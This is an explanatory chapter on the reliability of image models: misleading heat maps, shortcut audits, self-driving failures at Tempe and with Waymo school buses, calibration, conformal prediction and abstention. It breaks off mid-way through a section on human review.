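Developers often look for shortcuts with a heat map, which colours each part of an image according to its estimated contribution to the output. Many methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the map highlights a hospital marker, developers may naturally conclude that the model relies on it. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a photographer's watermark highlighted in pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in those pictures than in pictures of cars.

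Clark and colleagues tested this reasoning in their watermark experiment. They trained some networks on photos where the watermark could help identify dogs, some on photos where it was equally common on cats and dogs, and some on photos without watermarks. They then applied five heat-map methods to all the networks. If the maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly for the networks that used it as a cue.

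The watermarked area stood out for all of the networks, typically receiving about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar importance maps.

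Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly show which parts of a picture stand out. They tested modest networks on cats, dogs, other animals and vehicles, so other methods or models may do better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also consider maps based on pixel-by-pixel changes unreliable. They prefer to remove whole regions and see when the model's answer changes.

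Even an accurate heat map would show only where a cue is. A highlighted lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia or the image sharpness typical of a particular scanner. Cues that affect the whole image, such as staining, may not appear as a distinct area. Editing the image, as in DeGrave's marker swap, gives better evidence because it tests whether changing the cue changes the output. Heat maps are still useful for choosing which edits to try.

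### Auditing for several shortcuts

An average heat map can also hide shortcuts that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that looks for several shortcuts at once. For each image, it compares heat maps from three models: the examined model, one trained to predict a suspected shortcut such as the patient's sex, and a reference model trained on balanced data. If a region of the examined model's heat map resembles the same region of the shortcut model's, after accounting for the reference model, the audit counts it as evidence of a shortcut. The software then groups images with similar patterns.

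In one test, researchers trained models to find fluid around the lungs on X-rays chosen so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the condition. On balanced test images, accuracy differed between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis by 37 percentage points for one type of network and 41 for another. Some of the patterns the audit found centred on the breast shadow or on areas below the lungs. Across five collections of images, the 20% of images that the audit rated riskiest contained far more than 20% of the errors.

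The audit depends on heat maps, so Clark's criticism applies to it, but the researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered. They weakened the network's internal signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from the regions relevant to the diagnosis. After five rounds, the 37-point gap had shrunk to about 17 points, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Weakening randomly shuffled regions did not reduce the gap. On tissue slides, where the shortcut was how slides from each medical centre looked, the gap fell only from about 32 points to 25. The researchers had planted all of these shortcuts and specified which attribute the audit should check, so an unsuspected shortcut would be harder to find.

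### How far retraining removes shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Achara and colleagues reduced the gaps from 37 and 41 points to 10 and 12 by training on equal numbers of images from each combination of sex and diagnosis.

When balanced data are scarce, developers can change the training procedure. GroupDRO focuses training on the group with the highest loss, and last-layer retraining adjusts only the network's final layer, using balanced data. Developers can also edit the images, for example by replacing the background, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Alavi compared these methods by their accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds photographed on land.

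| Images and shortcut | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining | Exact edits | AI-generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Cars, background and nearby object | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Hair colour, gender | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% | – | 42.8% |
| Dogs, several backgrounds | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% | – | 46.5% |

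Retraining can work very well when developers know the shortcut and can alter it precisely. Exact edits were possible only for the bird and car pictures, because researchers had assembled those from separate parts. AI-generated edits often left the shortcut in place, and they did not help on the hair-colour task. None of the methods reached 50% on the hardest dog pictures.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model worse on some images. Suppose the animal in a picture adds 2 points to the score for the right answer, and the background and a watermark each add or subtract 3. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the model answers correctly. If training removes the background's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model answers incorrectly. On real bird photos, removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on images with a misleading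 watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

The edits can introduce errors. If an edit accidentally turns a land bird into a water bird but keeps the old label, the network learns to rely less on the bird. When 5% of the edits had this fault and only the background shortcut was addressed, accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

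Retraining can improve accuracy on unfamiliar images without reducing it on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues repeatedly masked the parts of an image that a network relied on for its answer, so that it had to learn other features of the object, such as a swan's wings as well as its head. With one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on ImageNet's ordinary photos and by 18% on a set of artistic renderings. The method suits objects with several recognisable parts better than a disease whose only visible sign is a faint shadow.

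GroupDRO and last-layer retraining need labels that identify the groups, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical collections often lack these labels. Software can sometimes identify the groups without labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple clustering program to sort the collapsed-lung X-rays by how the network represented them. In the cluster with more errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the other. The same program failed to separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

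No algorithm can always identify shortcuts from the training images and labels alone. If a round marker and a shadow predict pneumonia equally well in the training data, nothing in those data indicates which one will stop predicting it elsewhere. Somebody has to supply the missing information, for instance with images from other hospitals or a radiologist's knowledge that a drain is a treatment.

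## Rare situations and how to measure rare failures

Developers can often expose a shortcut or a distribution shift by testing a model on images from a new source. Such a test is less likely to reveal failures in rare situations, which occur in normal use, but so seldom that the training and test data contain few or no examples of them.

Unlike a distribution shift, a rare situation can cause failures even when the training data and the data in use have the same distribution, because the training sample is too small. Suppose a situation arises once every 100,000 miles and the developers record 50,000 miles of driving. They have about a 61% chance of recording no examples. More driving on the same roads would eventually supply some, but if the distribution shift is from sunny California to snowy roads, more driving in California would never supply pictures of snow.

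Average test scores hardly change when a model fails in a rare situation. If one test image in 10,000 shows that situation and the model gets every such image wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. But there are many kinds of rare situations. If a thousand kinds each arise once in a million miles, a car will encounter one of them every thousand miles on average.

Driving software must detect what is around the car, predict where each object will move, and plan what the car should do. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a crash or a traffic violation, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

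### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in the six seconds before the crash.

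| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
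| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels then disrupted the prediction. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, and without that record it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would move as objects with that label normally do, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane. It did not predict that she would cross the road until 1.2 seconds before impact.

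Correctly predicting the pedestrian's path could have saved her, even though the software mislabelled her. When it first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres away. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

The planning rules made things worse. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before hitting her.

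The supervising driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for automated driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

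Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Neither change required more training images. The designers could also have foreseen, before any crash, that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its red lights or stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. In Austin, one stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

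Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis had stopped or were stopping for the buses, so the system had detected them. But a software release dated 20 August had changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and it sometimes classified the waiting taxi as being in the bus's way. An older planning rule, meant to stop taxis from blocking buses, then moved the taxi forward. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed.

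Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that gave priority to staying stopped, and in December it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May.

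One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. November's change to the planning rule could not have prevented this violation, because the software relied on the worker to recognise the bus and its signals, and the worker got it wrong. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop.

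In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since the affected release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 over the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

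### How much a clean record proves

A company that fixes a rare fault needs to know how long the system must run without a failure before the record means much. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

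(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For example, if a system encounters 300 stopped school buses without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate in such encounters is 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were above 1%, 300 encounters without a failure would be unlikely.

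Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles. Even if the software had driven every mile without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be about one per 187,000 miles, roughly 500 times the rate for American drivers.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for driverless cars in general. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, the required distance is

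n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

with no deaths at all. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. The human rate has since been somewhat higher in some years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the distance to about 224 million miles.

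Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they covered this distance in service, mostly while carrying or collecting passengers, rather than in trials before launch. Waymo's headline comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, so the mileage alone does not show that the cars meet the standard for deaths.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. But driverless cars receive frequent software updates. Suppose a fleet has driven 210 million miles without a death, 200 million on old software and 10 million on a new version. All the miles together give an upper limit of 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, but the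 new version's miles alone give a limit of 30.

Most updates change only part of the software, so miles driven before an update usually still provide some evidence about the new version. How much is hard to estimate, because a small change can interact with code that previously worked. Waymo's miles before August 2025 could not have revealed the school-bus fault, which depended on the new prediction method.

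### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a useful comparison after fewer miles. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers that it derives from police records and traffic volumes. The latest comparison covers the 271.3 million miles driven to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences Waymo published. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

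| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and those involving cyclists were 86% less frequent.

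The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is 68% lower, though given chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost exactly the reduction in Waymo's own data.

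The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but there were few crashes. The weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police (Streetsblog USA, 2026). Waymo's comparison of injury crashes shows a 90% reduction in San Francisco.

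A third comparison used insurance claims, which do not depend on the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving the latest cars, which have modern safety features, so better vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

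The estimates have also stayed stable through years of software updates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the figure at 271.3 million miles is 82%. This suggests that updates so far have not seriously worsened the overall injury rate, though it does not guarantee that the next one will be safe.

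### "It errs less than people do, so use it"

These results support an argument for putting driverless cars on the road. If the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same journeys, replacing the drivers prevents injuries. The argument holds only if the two crash rates cover the same roads and the same severity of crash, the records for both are complete, and any new kinds of error are acceptable.

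Waymo has done a lot to compare its cars with humans driving on similar roads. Its benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. But as Quartz (2026) reports, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their record is therefore little help in predicting how they would perform on rural roads or in snow, and no help in predicting how another company's cars would perform.

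Comparisons with human drivers need to match collisions by severity because Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while police records leave out most small bumps. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing injuries and airbag deployments avoids most of this problem. There is still too little data to compare deaths precisely. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison even if Waymo's cars caused none.

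Incomplete reporting affects both the human and the Waymo crash rates. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The result for serious injuries is more sensitive to missing reports. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would reduce the 95% figure to 90%.

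The premise about new kinds of error is the hardest to settle with crash statistics. Passing a stopped school bus counts as a crash only if the car hits something, so the violations in Austin and Atlanta did not affect Waymo's crash rates. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five of them did on 12 January, but each makes the error separately. A faulty software release can put the same error into thousands of cars within weeks. A good fix can spread just as quickly, which is impossible with human drivers.

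Driverless cars could also cause new kinds of crash by behaving in ways that other drivers don't expect, for example by braking suddenly and being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark, because they fell less than other types did. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than cars with human drivers.

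The best reason to accept the argument is the harm that waiting can do. If Waymo's estimate is right, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes. A regulator who required proof about deaths before allowing any driverless service would have accepted those crashes, and might never have got the proof, because gathering it requires driverless miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that early use might help the cars improve faster, but warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

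The best objection is that a low average crash rate does not excuse a particular fault that the company could correct or avoid. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a standard. A human driver with a spotless record still has to stop for a school bus. The Austin school district asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply. A pause of a few hours on school days would have kept most of the safety benefit while Waymo worked on the fault. The crash statistics are a strong argument against banning Waymo's cars from the streets where they now drive, but a weak one against such a narrow restriction.

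## Confidence scores and when a model should abstain

A model abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of answering. For example, before one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, its software sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. Choosing which cases to pass on requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, and the confidence scores that models produce are often poor estimates.

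### Three numbers that look alike

A similarity score is one program's measure of how alike two faces are. A classifier's confidence is the share that softmax assigns to the chosen label, such as 73% for "cat" when the picture showed a teapot. The probability of being right is how often answers of that kind are correct, which people have to estimate by checking answers against the truth.

NIST and the National Academies warn against reading similarity scores as probabilities of a match. People can easily make this mistake, as in a Florida arrest that followed a "93 percent match". A higher score from one program can be weaker evidence than a lower score from another. When Grother compared two photos of John Lennon, a 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would score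 at least that high.

The probability of a match also depends on the base rate, so a common scale would not solve the problem. Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, convert scores into probabilities with the formula for the share of alerts that are right. They replace the sensitivity with how common a particular score is among pairs of photos of the same person, and the false positive rate with how common it is among pairs of photos of different people.

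Suppose a score is 1,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among other pairs. If half of all the pairs compared are same-person pairs, a pair with that score has a 99.9% probability of being a match. If only one in 10,000 is, the probability is 9%.

Neto and colleagues assume that half of all comparisons are of the same person. In tests on four public collections, their estimates were usually much closer to the true rates than those of earlier methods. They note that an operator can replace one half with a share that suits the application, but police who scan a crowd do not know what that share is.

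### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

ECE = sum over groups of (predictions in group / all predictions) × |share right − average confidence|

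Here is an invented example with ten predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Number right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives 0.085 + 0.025 + 0.010, an ECE of 0.12. The model is overconfident by 12 percentage points on average.

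A real test needs far more than ten predictions, and the result depends partly on where the groups begin and end. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that always predicts "healthy" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses every sick patient. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. This score also improves when a model is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

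### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and this extra confidence may not be justified on new images.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into percentages. The teapot's raw scores were 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for horse.

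| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 (no change) | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 54% | 25% | 21% |

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence by dividing its output scores by a single positive number, T, before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held out from training. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut one network's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

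Calibration has improved since then, partly because developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. Those adapted from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, including on images from new places or scanners. The choice of foundation model still matters. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, report that models with worse calibration generally remained worse after temperature scaling.

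### Confidence at another hospital

A temperature that works on one hospital's images may not work on another's. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. The table gives the AUC for two findings.

| Network | Collapsed lung, CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | Fluid around the lung, CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR |
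|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.932 → 0.855 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.935 → 0.810 | 0.926 → 0.853 |

ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for fluid around the lung but fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for collapsed lungs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had been underconfident on the Stanford images, and that collapsed lungs were more common in the new collection, which happened to offset this. An average over both findings would have hidden the increase in error for fluid around the lung.

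The ranking for collapsed lungs also reversed, with DenseNet ahead on the Stanford images and ResNet ahead on the others. This is weak evidence about which network is better, because the confidence intervals overlap in both tests. The Stanford test had only 202 X-rays, and at the study's 3.5% rate, about seven of them showed a collapsed lung.

The researchers then chose temperatures on the Stanford images and applied them to the new ones. ECE hardly changed, but the average confidence of wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and finding. For ResNet and fluid around the lung, it rose from 0.721 to 0.764. This happened because the chosen temperatures were below 1, and a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. At a hospital where the networks make more mistakes, the correction therefore raises the confidence of more wrong answers.

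A hospital can avoid this by choosing the temperature on its own labelled images. Developers who have none from the new site can instead add some irrelevant pictures, close-ups of textures, when calibrating a single model. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this improved calibration on images from new sources but often worsened it on images from the original one. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Averaging the outputs of several models improved calibration on both, but adding texture pictures in that case often did harm.

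### Keeping the confident answers

The simplest rule for abstaining is to refer every case where the model's confidence is below a threshold. Researchers plot the error rate on the remaining cases against coverage, the share of cases the model keeps. The ten predictions from the calibration example give three points on such a curve.

| Lowest confidence kept | Share kept | Error rate on cases kept |
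|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% |

The error rate falls as the model refers more cases, but one of the five most confident answers is still wrong. A confidence threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude some correct answers.

With only two possible answers, temperature scaling cannot improve this curve, because it changes the confidence values but not their order, so the same cases are referred first. Calibration matters for deciding where on the curve to stop. As with alerts, the right point depends on how the harm of a wrong decision compares with the burden of a referral.

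If an error is 50 times as bad as a referral, the model should refer every case in which it has more than a 1-in-50 chance of being wrong. For a calibrated model, those are the cases with confidence below 98%. An overconfident model that reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time would decide cases that it should refer.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Some systems also abstain on images that look unlike the training data. One common method treats low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Another takes the list of numbers the network computes for the image just before its final layer and measures its distance from the lists for the training images.

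Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures whether an input differs from the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has some of those cat features, the network can confidently call it a cat. Conversely, a blurred cat may get low confidence even if the training set was full of blurred cats.

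In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A distance-based detector then tried to pick out pictures of dogs, which the network had never seen. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way, and the detector could use only that representation. Using larger networks, averaging several networks and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not remove the underlying problem.

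Detectors of unfamiliar images do reasonably well on some benchmarks, and a hospital that often receives X-rays of the wrong body part could train a separate model to reject them. But even a perfect detector would miss many confident errors, because a model can be wrong about an image that resembles its training data. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain would not look unfamiliar, but a model that relies on drains to recognize collapsed lungs may confidently call it healthy.

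### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction lets a model abstain partially by giving a set of possible answers when one is not enough. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a procedure that works with any classifier. Developers choose how often they want the set to contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time.

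1. They collect a calibration set, for example 99 labelled images that the model did not see in training.
2. For each image, they subtract the model's confidence in the correct label from 1. The result is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

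An image with 73% for cat, 16% for dog and 11% for horse would get the set "cat or dog".

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

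The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only images from the same source as the calibration images. It does not cover the teapot, whose set would also be "cat or dog".

The guarantee can also fail when only the hospital changes. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on tissue slides from five clinics. It held for the clinics that had supplied the training images but not for the other two, until the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 images from those two. It also failed when they changed only how common tumours were in the test set. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested kidney disease models that did not use images, the prediction sets for a second group of patients included the right answer less than 30% of the time instead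 of 90%.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across patients. Suppose 80% of patients are easy cases, whose prediction sets include the correct answer 95% of the time, and 20% are hard cases, whose sets include it 70% of the time. The average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the rate for hard cases is far lower. At a clinic where half the patients are hard cases, the average would be only 82.5%.

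Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in photos of seven skin conditions. The sets included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles, and less often for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), however, reports fairly stable results across age groups, sexes and types of lesion in images of the mouth and skin.

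Developers can calibrate each group separately, but small groups may not have enough data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration patients per group, because with fewer, the procedure must include every label. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, restored the promised rate for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients.

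Prediction sets are also less useful when there are only two possible answers, since a doctor learns nothing from "benign or malignant". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a model can meet a 90% guarantee by giving both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. A doctor therefore cannot assume that single answers are right 90% of the time.

### What abstention costs

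Abstention leaves people with the harder cases. Suppose a model classifies 80% of X-rays with an error rate of 2% and refers the rest to radiologists, who normally get 5% of X-rays wrong. If they also got 5% of the referred X-rays wrong, the overall error rate would be 2.6%. If the referred X-rays were so difficult that the radiologists got 15% of them wrong, the overall rate would be 4.6%, only slightly below the 5% expected if radiologists read every X-ray.

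Models may also refer some groups more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in the training data. If a model refers 5% of 900 majority patients and 30% of 100 minority patients, the minority makes up 10% of patients but 40% of referrals. The extra referrals could help minority patients if a specialist looks at the image the same day, but could harm them if they have to travel to another clinic, like the patients in Thailand whose eye photos the software rejected.

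Other groups suffer because the model refers too few of their cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five image and text datasets in which models could use a shortcut. Average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others. When models identified hair colour in photos of faces, that group's accuracy fell.

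Abstaining on uncertain cases can lower a model's accuracy for a group of patients if a shortcut makes the model confidently wrong about them. Suppose a model relies on chest tubes to detect fluid around the lung, and it is right about 60 of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube. It is confident in 30 of the 60 right answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If it abstains on the rest, it decides 60 cases and gets 30 right, so its accuracy on this group falls from 60% to 50%.

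Jones and colleagues avoided most of this by first training the models with GroupDRO, which needs group labels, to make them about equally accurate across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group.

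## Whether human review catches the errors

A police force or hospital does not have to rely on a model's confidence to decide which cases people see. It can have a person check every output before anyone acts on it. The British government defends police face recognition partly on this ground. The argument that such a check makes a machine's errors harmless has four premises:

1. When an output is wrong, the reviewer can see that it is wrong.
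2. The reviewer has information that the machine lacks.
3. The reviewer has the time and authority to disagree.
4. The reviewer does disagree when the machine is wrong.

If all four hold, few wrong outputs become wrong decisions. But the argument leaves out the cases where the machine is right, and a reviewer who overturns correct outputs adds errors. Let m be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

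m × c > (1 − m) × r

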